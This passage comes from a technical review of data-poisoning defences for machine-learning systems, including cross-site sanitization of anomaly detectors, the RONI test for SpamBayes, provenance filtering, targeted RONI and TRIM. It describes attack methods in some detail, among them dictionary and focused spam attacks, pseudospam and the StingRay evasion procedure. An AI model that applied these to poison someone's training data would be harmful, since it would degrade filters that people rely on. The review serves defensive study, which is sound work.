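Here M_san is the site's sanitized model, M_abn1 and M_abn2 are the abnormal models from other sites, and M_cross is the result. For Anagram, the site deletes from M_san every byte sequence that also appears in any of the received models.

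Direct differencing requires models whose contents can be subtracted, as lists of byte sequences can. Payl's averages cannot. Indirect differencing gets round this by returning to the packets:

1. Test each packet in the second set of traffic against the site's own sanitized model, and continue with those it labels normal.
2. Test these packets against every abnormal model received. A label of "normal" now means that the packet resembles traffic another site removed.
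3. If even one abnormal model gives that label, set the packet aside for a new abnormal model.
4. Train a new detector on the packets that remain.

The second step needs its own threshold. Anagram's threshold for the sanitized model was 0.4, and Cretu and colleagues used 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the abnormal models. A packet therefore counts as abnormal when at least about 40% of its byte sequences appear in another site's abnormal model. Suppose 10 of a legitimate request's 100 sequences are in such a model. Direct differencing deletes those 10, which raises the detector's anomaly score for this request and any other that contains them. Indirect differencing keeps all 100, because 10% is below the 40% cutoff.

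The researchers poisoned each of the three servers with each of the four attacks, then cleaned the poisoned model with the abnormal models of the other two servers. Both methods restored detection to 100% in every case, but they differed in false positives and in how much computation they needed.

| Average over the four attacks | www1 | www | lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, poisoned | 44.94% | 51.78% | 47.53% |
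| False positive rate, poisoned | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.25% |
| False positive rate after direct differencing | 0.24% | 0.71% | 0.48% |
| False positive rate after indirect differencing | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| Byte sequences in the poisoned model | 1,160,235 | 1,270,009 | 43,768 |
| Removed by direct differencing | 64,777 | 44,180 | 6,655 |
| Removed by indirect differencing | 231 | 201 | 179 |
| Time for direct differencing | 14 s | 26 s | 17 s |
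| Time for indirect differencing | 33 min | 29 min | 11 min |

Direct differencing removed 15% of the lists model and smaller shares of the others, and nearly all of what it removed was legitimate. Abnormal models contain far more than attacks because the vote also removes one-off strings and rare requests. The abnormal model from www1 held 2.3 million byte sequences, twice as many as the server's sanitized model. Indirect differencing removed about 200 sequences from each model, roughly the number in one packet, so it probably removed very little besides the poison. The half hour of computing it takes is acceptable because a new slice arrives only every two or three hours.

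Ciocarlie's thesis reports the same experiment with somewhat different false positive rates. For direct differencing on the lists server, the rate is 0.16% in the thesis and 0.48% in the paper. In both versions, direct differencing raises false positives on all three servers and indirect differencing does not.

### When sharing fails

The perfect detection rates depend on how the researchers set up the experiment. Whenever they poisoned one server, they left the other two clean, and those servers' abnormal models already contained the attack. The experiment shows that a site can remove the poison once a collaborator has caught it, but it doesn't measure how often a collaborator would catch it.

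Cretu and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to identify every collaborating site and poison them all over the same period, because any site where the attack was brief would detect it and share the evidence. Ciocarlie adds that this would take a lot of resources even for someone with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that may number 350,000, and that collaborators might notice the same addresses attacking all of them.

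An attacker who wants to blind one site's detector can do so with less effort by sending the payload to that site alone. No other site will have seen it, so no abnormal model will contain it unless it resembles an earlier attack. Cross-sanitization should therefore work well against widespread attacks that persist at one site. It offers much less protection against an attacker with a single target, although Cretu and colleagues present it as a defence against targeted attacks too.

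Sharing models also requires honest collaborators, because a dishonest site could fill its abnormal model with byte sequences from another site's legitimate traffic. Direct differencing would delete those sequences from the victim's model, and the victim's detector would then flag ordinary requests. Indirect differencing is harder to abuse because the false model must cover about 40% of a packet's sequences to remove the packet, but one such model is enough. The victim would have trouble spotting the fraud among millions of sequences, particularly if sites exchange models in an encoded form that hides their contents, as Cretu and colleagues suggest for privacy.

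They acknowledge this kind of attack but leave it out of scope. As future work, they mention reputation systems, which give more weight to participants with a good record, and Byzantine robustness, which means that a system reaches correct results even when some participants lie. They add that an attacker could take over a trustworthy site after it has joined, and they call trusted insiders an inherently hard problem. Ciocarlie's chapter on sharing assumes that the sites trust each other fully.

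Cretu and colleagues also propose that when a site's own model and a received one classify a packet differently, the site can send the packet to its instrumented server to see whether it causes harm. They intended this for differences that arise because sites have different traffic, but it might also expose a false report about a harmless request. They did not test it with a dishonest site.

### A trial on live traffic

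The three servers in these experiments belonged to one department. In *Cross-domain Collaborative Anomaly Detection* (2011), Boggs, Hiremagalore and colleagues, including Stavrou and Stolfo, who had worked on the original method, extended the idea to two universities. They collected eight weeks of requests to Columbia's computer science server and George Mason University's main server in late 2010, then three more weeks with a second George Mason server added. They kept only requests that contained user input, about 4 million of more than 180 million packets.

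Each site ran Anagram with micro-model voting, automatic calibration and the exchange of abnormal models. The sites also exchanged alerts, which was the main subject of the study. The system reported an attack only if a request that one site found abnormal shared at least 80% of its byte sequences with an abnormal request at another. Sites sent the alerts as Bloom filters, compact records that can show whether a given sequence is present without listing what they contain.

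The traffic data support sharing abnormal models between sites. Boggs and colleagues encoded each model as a string of bits and counted the bits that two models had in common. Normal models from the two universities shared 3% of their bits on average, and abnormal models shared 10%. The two George Mason servers were no more alike than servers at different universities, so a large organisation might gain from sharing models among its own sites.

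But sites also receive some of the same unusual, harmless requests. Over the eight weeks, matching alerts covered 19,478 attack requests and 46,653 legitimate ones. The most frequent false alarm came from a browser plug-in for Microsoft Office that sends an unusual request to every server its user visits. Others came from the administration pages of little-used blogs. These requests are rare at every site, so each site's vote would tend to remove them, and sharing the abnormal models would spread the mistake.

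Boggs and colleagues removed most of these false alarms by ignoring everything that matched during the first week. That left 263 distinct attacks and 13 distinct false alarms, with a false positive rate of 0.03%. Columbia's detector on its own would have given an operator about 83 new alerts a day to check, compared with about four with sharing. The researchers argue that ignoring the first week gives attackers no advantage, because any attack in that week would already have done its damage. A poisoner might still benefit by sending two sites a harmless request during that week that resembles a later attack, since the system would then ignore the attack too.

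Cross-sanitization assumes that the same attack will not saturate every site at once. Matching alerts reached the second university an average of ten and a half days after the first, but the gap ranged from under two minutes to 49 days. A long gap gives the second site time to act on a warning, but the site attacked first may get help only after it has trained on the poisoned data.

Some of the abnormal models were empty, which Boggs and colleagues attribute to micro-models that agreed to accept all the traffic from the period. They left the empty models out of the averages, but collaborators cannot use an empty model to clean their training data.

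The third server added nine distinct attacks to the 80 that the first two had found together. It also added three of the five distinct false alarms that remained in December. When the researchers required a match at all three sites, they eliminated the false alarms but detected only eight of the 89 attacks. Such a rule would also limit the harm one dishonest site could do, but in a group this small it would miss most attacks.

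The researchers did not insert any poison or include a dishonest site. They could not calculate a detection rate because they had no complete list of the attacks in their traffic. They checked alerts by hand and against signatures written later. Their results show that different sites receive similar attacks and that sharing models can cut an operator's work. Cross-sanitization remains untested against a deliberate poisoner on a live network.

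### No independent adaptive test

A limited search of the literature up to 2026 found no independent test of micro-model voting against an adaptive poisoner. Two surveys describe the method but don't test it. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) repeats the designers' claim that it greatly improves unlabelled training data. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) follows its description with a warning about adaptive attacks, but the work it cites, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), attacks other filters, which use nearest neighbours, training loss or singular values. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) measured poisoning of an anomaly detector that used principal component analysis, a way of summarising the main patterns in data, rather than a vote over time slices.

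The designers' own test therefore remains the main evidence on deliberate poisoning of the vote. It used a fixed packet in every slice, one detector and one voting threshold. The easier attacks calculated above use only the busiest slices or inflate the weights with harmless traffic. They follow from the voting rule, but how well they would work on a real network is unknown.

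## Rejecting messages that lower accuracy on held-out mail

Training mail for a spam filter is usually labelled, so a defender can measure the harm a message does instead of judging whether it looks unusual. The defender trains the filter with and without the message, compares the two versions' accuracy on a held-out set of labelled mail, and drops the message if including it lowers accuracy. Nelson and colleagues proposed this test, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), in 2008 to stop two attacks they had designed against the SpamBayes filter.

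### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks each message into words, parts of web addresses and pieces of the header, and records only whether each one occurs. Its raw score for a word is the ratio p = s / (s + h) introduced earlier, where s and h are the shares of spam and ham that contain the word. A word seen in one spam message and no ham would then score 1, although a single message is very little evidence. SpamBayes therefore pulls the score towards 0.5. With the default settings that Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, his doctoral thesis, lists, the final score is

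f = (0.5 + n·p) / (1 + n)

where n is the number of training messages that contain the word. A word that has never appeared scores 0.5. A word found in one spam message and no ham scores 0.75, and one found in ten spam messages and no ham scores 0.95.

To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical test that pools independent pieces of evidence. For m words, the method gives

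S = q·(1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(m−1)/(m−1)!)

where q is the product of the m word scores and L = −ln q. S is close to 1 when the words point to spam. SpamBayes calculates a second number, H, in the same way from 1 − f, so H is close to 1 when the words point to ham. The message's score is (S + 1 − H) / 2, which the filter compares with its cutoffs of 0.15 and 0.9.

### Why spam full of ordinary words works

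Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and an attacker adds 100 spam messages that each contain every word in the language. The table shows the effect on three words that were each nine times as common in ham as in spam before the attack.

| Word found in | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 9 ham, 1 spam | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 90 ham, 10 spam | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 900 ham, 100 spam | 0.10 | 0.18 |

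A short message with one word of each kind scores 0.02 before the attack, which is clearly ham, and 0.60 afterwards, which is "unsure". A message with four of the rare words and one of the most common scores 0.95 and goes to the spam folder. Legitimate mail contains many such rare words, including names, product codes and technical terms.

Nelson traces the weakness to two assumptions in SpamBayes. The filter scores each word separately, so an attacker can add as many words as will fit without weakening the effect on any of them. The filter also ignores words that a message lacks, so a few rare words with shifted scores can decide the result. The attack also slightly lowers the spam scores of words it leaves out, because the number of spam messages rises while the number containing those words stays the same.

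Before the SpamBayes experiments, Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) had reviewed attacks that add words to spam to raise a filter's false positives, and it recommended regular retraining as a defence. But retraining on incoming mail also lets the attacker's messages affect the filter, so it helps only if the mail is clean or someone cleans it first.

### The dictionary attack

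A dictionary attack stuffs spam with common words, so the attacker needs to know only which language the victim uses. Nelson and colleagues built the attack from two word lists: the 98,568-word dictionary of Aspell, a spelling checker, and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an internet discussion network. They drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection and added attack messages labelled as spam.

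The Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of ham with 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set. Nelson later repeated the experiment with an additional, shorter list and obtained these rates at the same contamination level.

| Words in each attack message | Ham misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
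| 98,568 Aspell words | 18% |

These rates appear to count ham labelled "unsure" as well as ham labelled spam. Nelson treats the two errors as almost equally bad, because a user who has to search an "unsure" folder for real mail gains little from the filter. The Usenet list did as much damage as the Aspell dictionary, which is four times as long, because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in email. An attacker who chooses words well can therefore send much smaller messages.

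Attack messages that make up 1% of the training set account for a much larger share of its text. At 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training set, the Aspell attack contained seven times as many words as all the original mail. The shorter Usenet list contributed 1.8 times as many. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of words that the filter learns from each message.

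Nelson doubts that a size limit is enough. Fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the collection had more than 5,000 words, but its compilers had removed many attachments, so real mail may be longer. He also argues that an attacker could split the dictionary over more messages and have a similar effect, although he did not test this. If each word had to appear as often as before, splitting the 90,000-word list into pieces of 5,000 words would take 1,818 messages instead of 101, about 15% of the enlarged training set. The 25,000-word list would take 505 messages, just under 5%.

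There is little evidence that spammers used the attack. Mason wrote that a 2004 report had described something very similar, but that he had not seen spammers try it in the four years since. Nelson prints four emails that his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, which are strings of unrelated words and advertise nothing. He considers them possible attacks on a filter, but he saw too few to poison a large commercial mail service.

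### The focused attack

Nelson and colleagues tested the focused attack, which fills spam with the likely words of one expected message, on 20 target ham messages. They assumed that the attacker could guess each word in a target with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets from ham to spam or "unsure".

This result required more attack messages than the dictionary attack did. The researchers added 300 to an inbox of 5,000, or 6% (the paper says 16%, apparently by mistake). With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

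Nelson found a much stronger effect when he repeated the experiment with 10,000 messages. With 101 attack messages and half the words known, the filter misclassified more than 90% of the targets. He fixed the exact share of words the attacker knew and used only targets with more than 100 words. Long messages probably suit the attacker because even a partial guess covers many words. The attack's success depends on the choice of target, so neither 32% nor 90% is a general rate.

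Wrong guesses weaken the attack only a little, because the words it includes rise steeply in score while those it misses fall only slightly. A focused attack message can also be as short as ordinary mail, so a size limit would not stop it.

### The original RONI test

RONI checks one candidate message at a time. In the version that Nelson and colleagues published in 2008, the steps are:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the pool of training mail as a small training set, and another 50 as a validation set, which serves as the held-out set.
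2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Classify the 50 validation messages with both filters and count how many more errors the second one makes.
4. Repeat with new draws until there are five results, and average them.
5. Reject the candidate if the average harm is large.

One test of this defense used 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those two numbers would have caught all the attack messages and kept all the ordinary spam.

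About half of the 50 validation messages were ham, so the weakest attack message caused the filter to misclassify roughly 27% of the ham, compared with 18% for the most harmful ordinary message. This gap is encouraging, but the researchers found it by looking at both groups, and a defender would have to set a threshold before seeing the attack. The 120 ordinary messages were also all spam, so the test did not measure how much ham RONI would reject. Nelson and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

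They also tried leaving the poison in the training set and moving the filter's thresholds, but this was less promising than removing the poison. This defence trains a filter on half of the mail, then uses its scores for the other half to choose new cutoffs between ham, "unsure" and spam. It could work because a dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so spam may still score higher than ham. In the test, the filter never classified ham as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure" even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail, so it no longer did much filtering.

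### The effect of a tiny training set

Adding one message to a training set of 20 changes a filter a great deal, but adding one to a set of 10,000 changes it too little to measure. Suppose each set is half ham and half spam, and a word appears in a tenth of the ham and none of the spam. If the defender adds one dictionary message labeled as spam, the word then appears in one of 11 spam messages in the smaller set, nearly as often as in ham, but in only one of 5,001 in the larger set.

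| Size of training set | Word's score before | Word's score after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 messages | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 messages | 0.001 | 0.003 |

In the small set, the word stops counting as evidence of ham, because SpamBayes ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Most words in the validation mail will not appear in the 20 messages. They start at 0.5, and the dictionary message raises each one it contains to 0.75. A legitimate message then has dozens of words that count as evidence of spam.

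The small set magnifies the effect of ordinary mail in the same way. A normal spam message also moves each of its new words to 0.75, and whether those words occur in the validation ham is partly luck. A filter trained on 20 messages is also already unreliable, so a small change can reverse many of its decisions. This is probably why a harmless message could reduce the number of correct classifications by up to 4.4. Averaging five independent draws reduces the random variation by a factor of only about 2.2, the square root of five. More draws or larger sets would reduce it further, but larger training sets also weaken the effect the test is meant to detect.

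### Larger tests

*Misleading Learners*, a book chapter by Nelson and colleagues (2009), extended the work on SpamBayes with a third attack, which gets spam into the inbox. In 2010, Nelson's thesis and an article by Barreno and colleagues reported a larger test of RONI. The test started with an inbox of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and used RONI to judge 1,000 further messages. RONI tested each of these candidates on three pairs of sets drawn from the inbox, each pair with 100 messages for training and 100 for validation.

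In the larger test, the researchers also replaced the hand-picked threshold with a rule. They set aside 25 ham and 25 spam messages from the inbox for calibration and measured how much each one changed the filter's accuracy. They then rejected any candidate whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median change. They applied the rule separately to accuracy on ham and on spam, so a message that damaged either one was rejected.

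When the candidate mail contained no attack messages, RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of the ham and 3.1% of the spam. If the changes in accuracy followed a normal distribution, a cutoff at three standard deviations would reject only about 0.1% of messages on each measure. The much higher rate suggests that a few ordinary messages lower accuracy by an unusual amount, or that 50 calibration messages are too few to estimate the spread well.

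The researchers then tested RONI on candidates from three dictionary attacks. It rejected every attack message, and each was more than five standard deviations from the median. The next table gives the final filter's accuracy when attack messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000.

| Training mail | Ham classified as ham | Spam classified as spam |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no RONI | 97% | 80% |
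| No attack, after RONI | 95% | 87% |
| Every possible word, no RONI | 4.6% | 100% |
| Usenet words, no RONI | 47% | 99% |
| Aspell words, no RONI | 66% | 98% |
| Any of the three attacks, after RONI | 95% | 87% |

The poisoned filters catch nearly all spam because they classify so much mail as spam. RONI removes every attack message, so the results are the same for all three attacks as for mail without an attack. Without an attack, RONI lowers accuracy on ham by two percentage points and raises accuracy on spam by seven. Barreno and colleagues take the rise as a sign that some ordinary messages confuse the filter more than they help it.

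These results are strong evidence that RONI stops the basic dictionary attack. The cleaned filter still sorted mail well, and the rule for setting the threshold used no attack examples. But all three attacks put an enormous number of words into every message, which makes each message unusually easy to catch.

### The cost of retraining

RONI requires the defender to train and test several filters for every message. The 2008 procedure trains five filters with each candidate message, so screening 10,000 messages takes 50,000 filters. If the defender makes new draws for every message, it also takes another 50,000 filters trained without the candidate. Each training set is small, but training all 100,000 filters means processing about two million messages, roughly 200 times as many as training one filter on the whole inbox. The defender must then classify 50 validation messages with each filter,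 which adds five million classifications.

Reusing the same five draws for every candidate would save nearly half of this work, because the defender would train the five filters that exclude the candidate only once. But if those draws were unrepresentative, every decision would be affected. If the defender also reused the three pairs from the larger test, 10,000 candidates would require 30,003 filters and about three million classifications, not counting calibration.

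Barreno and colleagues found that RONI increased training time by a factor of about 100. They had not optimized their program or run it in parallel, and each message's test is independent of the others, so a mail provider could divide the work among many machines. SpamBayes is also quick to update, because adding a message only changes some word counts. The same procedure would be impractical for a model that takes hours to train, and later versions of the idea estimate a training item's influence instead of retraining.

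RONI may also make the filter slower to learn new kinds of spam. Such spam can look unlike older spam and share many words with ham, so training on it may lower accuracy on the held-out mail. RONI would then reject the examples the filter most needs. Barreno and colleagues raised this problem but did not measure how often it occurs.

### Harm outside the validation set

RONI can detect errors only on mail in its validation set. A dictionary attack shifts the scores of so many words that almost any sample of ham will show the damage. A focused attack targets one future message, which is not in the sample. If the target is a rival's bid, for example, the validation mail may contain none of the names that the attack uses.

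Nelson and colleagues reported in 2008 that RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary mail. The larger test measured this with 35 focused attacks, with attack messages again making up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages.

| Share of target's words guessed | Targets classified as ham, no RONI | Targets classified as ham, after RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
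| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words and 25% when the attacker guessed them all. Nelson suggests that a complete guess overlaps more with other people's mail, so the harm is more likely to appear in the validation set. An attacker could reduce this overlap by leaving out the target's most common words, whose scores are hard to shift anyway. Even without that precaution, the attack kept about four in five targets from being classified as ham.

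A bigger validation set would help only if it contained mail resembling the target. A defender who knew which messages an attacker might want to block could add similar ones, and some later versions of RONI test how each training message affects chosen targets. But an ordinary user can't list every message that someone might want to block.

For the same reason, RONI would probably miss the attack that *Misleading Learners* added. The attacker sends harmless text, such as a newspaper article, with headers like those of the spam to come, hoping the victim labels it as ham. Nelson calls such messages pseudospam. When they made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified more than 80% of the attacker's later spam, compared with about 10% before the attack. RONI does check accuracy on held-out spam, but spam from other senders has different headers, so accuracy on it would change little.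 Nelson reports no test of RONI against pseudospam.

Focused attacks also threaten newer filters. Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, describes how an attacker might poison Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine model so that it quarantines a rival company's email. The attacker copies the format of the rival's headers and adds obvious spam triggers to the body, so the messages are almost certain to be labeled spam. This attacker can choose headers, which Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker could not do.

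### Many messages that each do little harm

RONI tests each message separately, but the final filter is trained on all of them together. An attacker can therefore try to keep every message below the threshold and rely on their combined effect. In the 2008 test, a message could reduce the number of correctly classified ham messages by as much as 4.4 out of about 25 and still pass as ordinary spam.

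The focused attacks confirm part of this problem. Each message did little visible harm and most of them passed, but together they made the filter block the targeted emails. The SpamBayes experiments did not test whether small harms can also add up to a general loss of accuracy. The obvious way to attempt this is to split a dictionary into shorter messages. RONI might still catch messages of 5,000 common words each, because those words would affect much of the validation mail. Messages of a few hundred rare words each would probably be harder to catch, but the attacker would need far more of them.

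An adaptive poisoner, who knows that the victim uses RONI, could run the procedure on a public mail collection and shorten the attack messages until they passed. Nelson and colleagues did not try this, and all the dictionary attacks in their tests were designed before the defence. Testing messages in groups, as some later methods do, could expose their combined harm, but the defender must then decide which messages belong together.

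### Validation mail from an untrusted pool

The 2008 procedure draws its training and validation sets from the same pool of mail that it is supposed to clean. If the pool contains attack messages, some of them will end up in the small training sets. A filter already trained on one dictionary message has less accuracy left to lose, so a second one appears less harmful.

How often a draw contains attack messages depends on the attacker's share of the pool. If that share is 1%, a draw of 20 contains at least one attack message about 18% of the time. Suppose the candidate is the weakest attack message in the 2008 test, with an average harm of 6.8, and that it does no further harm in a contaminated draw. If one of the five draws is contaminated, the candidate's average falls to 5.4, which is still above the 4.4 of the worst ordinary message. If two or more are contaminated, which would happen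 about 23% of the time, the average falls to 4.1 or lower and the message passes. If the attacker controls 10% of the pool, a draw of 20 is contaminated 88% of the time, and the test would rarely work.

These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect, because a second dictionary message usually does some more harm and most attack messages are stronger than the weakest. But they leave out attack messages in the validation set. These are correctly labeled as spam, so a filter that has just trained on another copy will classify them correctly, and this improvement offsets some of the errors on ham.

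Larger training sets reduce the noise but are more likely to contain poison. At 1% contamination, a set of 100 messages has a 63% chance of including at least one attack message. The larger test avoided this by drawing all its sets from an initial inbox without added attacks and putting attack messages only among the candidates. The 2008 paper also mentions no attack messages in the pool it sampled. The perfect detection of dictionary attacks therefore assumes a clean starting set, and neither experiment tested a contaminated one.

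A defender could meet that condition by having people check a few hundred messages and using only those for the test. Securelist similarly recommends checking each model as a whole against a benchmark set with known correct answers. Reading a few hundred emails is feasible, unlike reading every packet in a network's traffic. However, a reader would correctly label a focused attack message as spam and leave it in the set, so the check would have to exclude suspicious messages as well as fix labels. The trusted set would also become outdated as mail changed, so the defender would have to replace old messages with new ones checked by hand.

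## Later held-out tests: groups of data, chosen targets and influence estimates

A message that does too little harm to fail RONI on its own may still fail if the defender tests it together with the sender's other messages. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues built a filter on this idea in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). They assume that an attacker controls some but not all of the sources that supply training data, such as sensors or user accounts, so the filter keeps or drops each source's data as a whole.

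### Testing all the data from one source

The filter needs a trusted held-out set and a record of each item's provenance, meaning where it came from, that the attacker cannot forge. It has five steps:

1. Divide the untrusted training data into segments, one for each source.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without one of the segments.
3. Test both models on the trusted set.
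4. If the model trained without the segment is more accurate, remove the segment permanently.
5. Do the same for each remaining segment.

Suppose 100 messages from one account each lower accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. RONI could not distinguish an effect that small from random variation, but removing all 100 messages would raise accuracy by about five points if the effects add up.

Grouping also reduces the number of models to train. The better model in each comparison becomes the baseline for the next, so 10,000 messages from 200 senders need 201 models, compared with up to 100,000 for the 2008 version of RONI. But each model trains on nearly the whole inbox instead of about 20 messages, so both methods process roughly two million messages in total. For an inbox of this size, grouping saves work only when senders average more than about 50 messages each.

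Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. They simulated devices that each sent only clean data or only poison, and compared the filter with the calibrated RONI from Nelson's thesis. In the main attack, the poisoner took legitimate points from an artificial data set, reversed their labels and moved them towards the other class. The table shows the final model's accuracy when each device sent 50 points.

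| Devices compromised | Clean data only | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Provenance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

When attackers controlled 30% of the devices, the model without a defence did no better than guessing, and RONI barely helped. The provenance filter recovered about half of the lost accuracy. When attackers controlled only 10%, however, the filter left the model less accurate than it was with no defence. This is probably because the filter drops a segment if the model is even slightly more accurate without it, so chance differences on the trusted set can lead it to discard all of an honest device's data. Calibrated RONI avoids this by requiring an unusually large effect before it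 discards data.

The filter also depends on having enough trusted data. In a test with 1,000 training points, 200 of them poison, it needed at least 120 trusted points to improve on no defence, and about 280 to come close to perfect filtering. It did better against another attack, which computes harmful images of handwritten digits, beating RONI with every size of trusted set.

For defenders without trusted data, Baracaldo and colleagues propose putting half of each source's data into the training set and half into an evaluation set. When the filter tests a source, it ignores that source's data in both sets. They used a simulation to show why this is necessary. In it, a compromised source had added 30 points to 200 legitimate ones. Removing its data from the training set alone appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation set still contained the source's false labels.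 Removing its data from both sets raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. They report no other test of this version of the filter.

An attacker with several sources could defeat that step, because poison from one source would remain in the evaluation set while the filter tested another. Baracaldo and colleagues leave this collusion for later work. An attacker with many cheap accounts could also send one message from each, and the filter would then test messages one at a time, as RONI does.

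The 2017 paper presents the method as an improvement on RONI, and Baracaldo (2018) called it "provenance-based RONI". Like RONI, it fails to detect focused attacks.

### Testing against a chosen target

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, addressed this problem by testing each training item's effect on the attacker's target instead of on general accuracy. Their method, targeted RONI, takes the target and its correct label as inputs and tests each training item as follows:

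1. Draw several small random subsets of the training data, using only subsets whose models classify the target correctly.
2. Add the item to each subset and train a new model on each.
3. Count how many of the new models misclassify the target.
4. Reject the item if that share exceeds a threshold.

Targeted RONI makes several passes through the data and lowers the threshold each time, so it removes the most harmful items first. But the defender must already know which item the model got wrong, so the method can help repair a model after someone notices an error but cannot protect a target that nobody anticipated.

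The researchers tested it against StingRay, an attack they designed to get past such defences. Suppose the attacker has written a malicious Android app and wants a malware detector to classify it as harmless. The attacker does not control the labels in the detector's training data, but can submit apps to it. StingRay then works like this:

1. Choose a harmless app that resembles the malicious one.
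2. Copy a few of the malicious app's features into it, such as the permissions it requests.
3. Measure the altered app's negative impact on a copy of the detector, and discard the app if the impact is too large.
4. Add the app to the poison, retrain the copy, and repeat until the copy classifies the malicious app as harmless.
5. Abandon the attack if the poison noticeably lowers the copy's overall performance.

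In the third step, the attacker runs much the same test as the defender. Each altered app shares only about ten features with the malicious one, but different apps share different features, so together they train the detector to treat the whole set as harmless. To check that the poison would be labeled harmless, Suciu and colleagues sent altered apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. When VirusTotal still rated the original app harmless, it also rated the altered version harmless 89% of the time.

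They ran StingRay against four classifiers, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of each. One detected malware, one classified images, one predicted which software flaws attackers would exploit, and one predicted which organisations would suffer data breaches. The last three columns of the table show the share of successful attacks that each defence reversed.

| Task | Average poison items | Attacks that succeeded | RONI | Targeted RONI | Micro-model voting |
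|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 16 | 70% | not run | not run | not run |
| Malware | 77 | 50% | 0% | 15% | removed all the data |
| Exploits | 7 | 6% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Data breaches | 18 | 34% | timed out | 20% | 55% |

Targeted RONI did better than RONI but still left most of the attacks in place. Its best result, 40%, was on the exploit predictor, but after the training data had been cleaned, that predictor scored only 67% of its original F1. F1 combines how many exploits a predictor finds with how many of its warnings are correct. Suciu and colleagues link the 40% to the small number of poison items in that attack and to the attacker's limited control over their features. With fewer items, each one has to cause more of the harm, which makes it easier to find.

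Suciu and colleagues obtained the zeros for RONI without giving it a clean held-out set, a setup they considered more realistic. Nelson and colleagues had drawn their held-out set from mail without added attacks. But a clean set would probably not have changed the result much, because the attacker had selected items with little effect on general accuracy. On malware, the comparison covers only the 97 successful attacks for which RONI finished running.

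The same experiment independently tests micro-model voting against deliberate poison, although StingRay controls how much harm each item does but not when it arrives. The vote reversed more than half of the attacks on the breach predictor, whose data follows organisations over time, and left the predictor with 91% of its original F1. On the exploit predictor, the vote identified the poison but also removed so many genuine exploit examples that F1 fell to a third of its original value. Both predictors were ordinary classifiers with labelled data, so the results may not carry over to the anomaly detectors that Cretu and colleagues designed the vote for.

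Lowering the rejection threshold catches more poison but also removes more clean data, and the attacker can respond with items that each do less harm. A defender might do better by combining the two repairs to test all the data from one source against a chosen target, but neither team tried this.

### Comparison with trimmed-loss regression

Small individual harms also defeat RONI in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, poisoned models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans and house prices. They compared RONI with their own defence, TRIM, which repeatedly fits a model to the points that agree with it best. If the training set has N points and p of them are poison, TRIM works as follows:

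1. Fit a model to N − p points chosen at random.
2. Measure every point's residual, the gap between its true value and the model's prediction.
3. Fit a new model to the N − p points with the smallest residuals.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the model's error stops changing.

TRIM is an alternative to held-out testing. It needs no held-out data, and its designers trace it to trimmed estimates in statistics, not to RONI.

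Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let α be the number of poison points divided by the number of clean ones. For ordinary linear regression, they show that on some subset containing a share 1 − α of the clean points,

error after trimming ≤ (error of a model trained on clean data) / (1 − α)

where both errors are averages of squared residuals. If poison makes up 20% of the training set, α is 0.25, so the error on some three quarters of the clean points can be at most 1.33 times what it would have been without the attack. The result does not limit the error on the remaining quarter. It also assumes that the defender has found the best possible set of points to keep, which the four steps do not guarantee.

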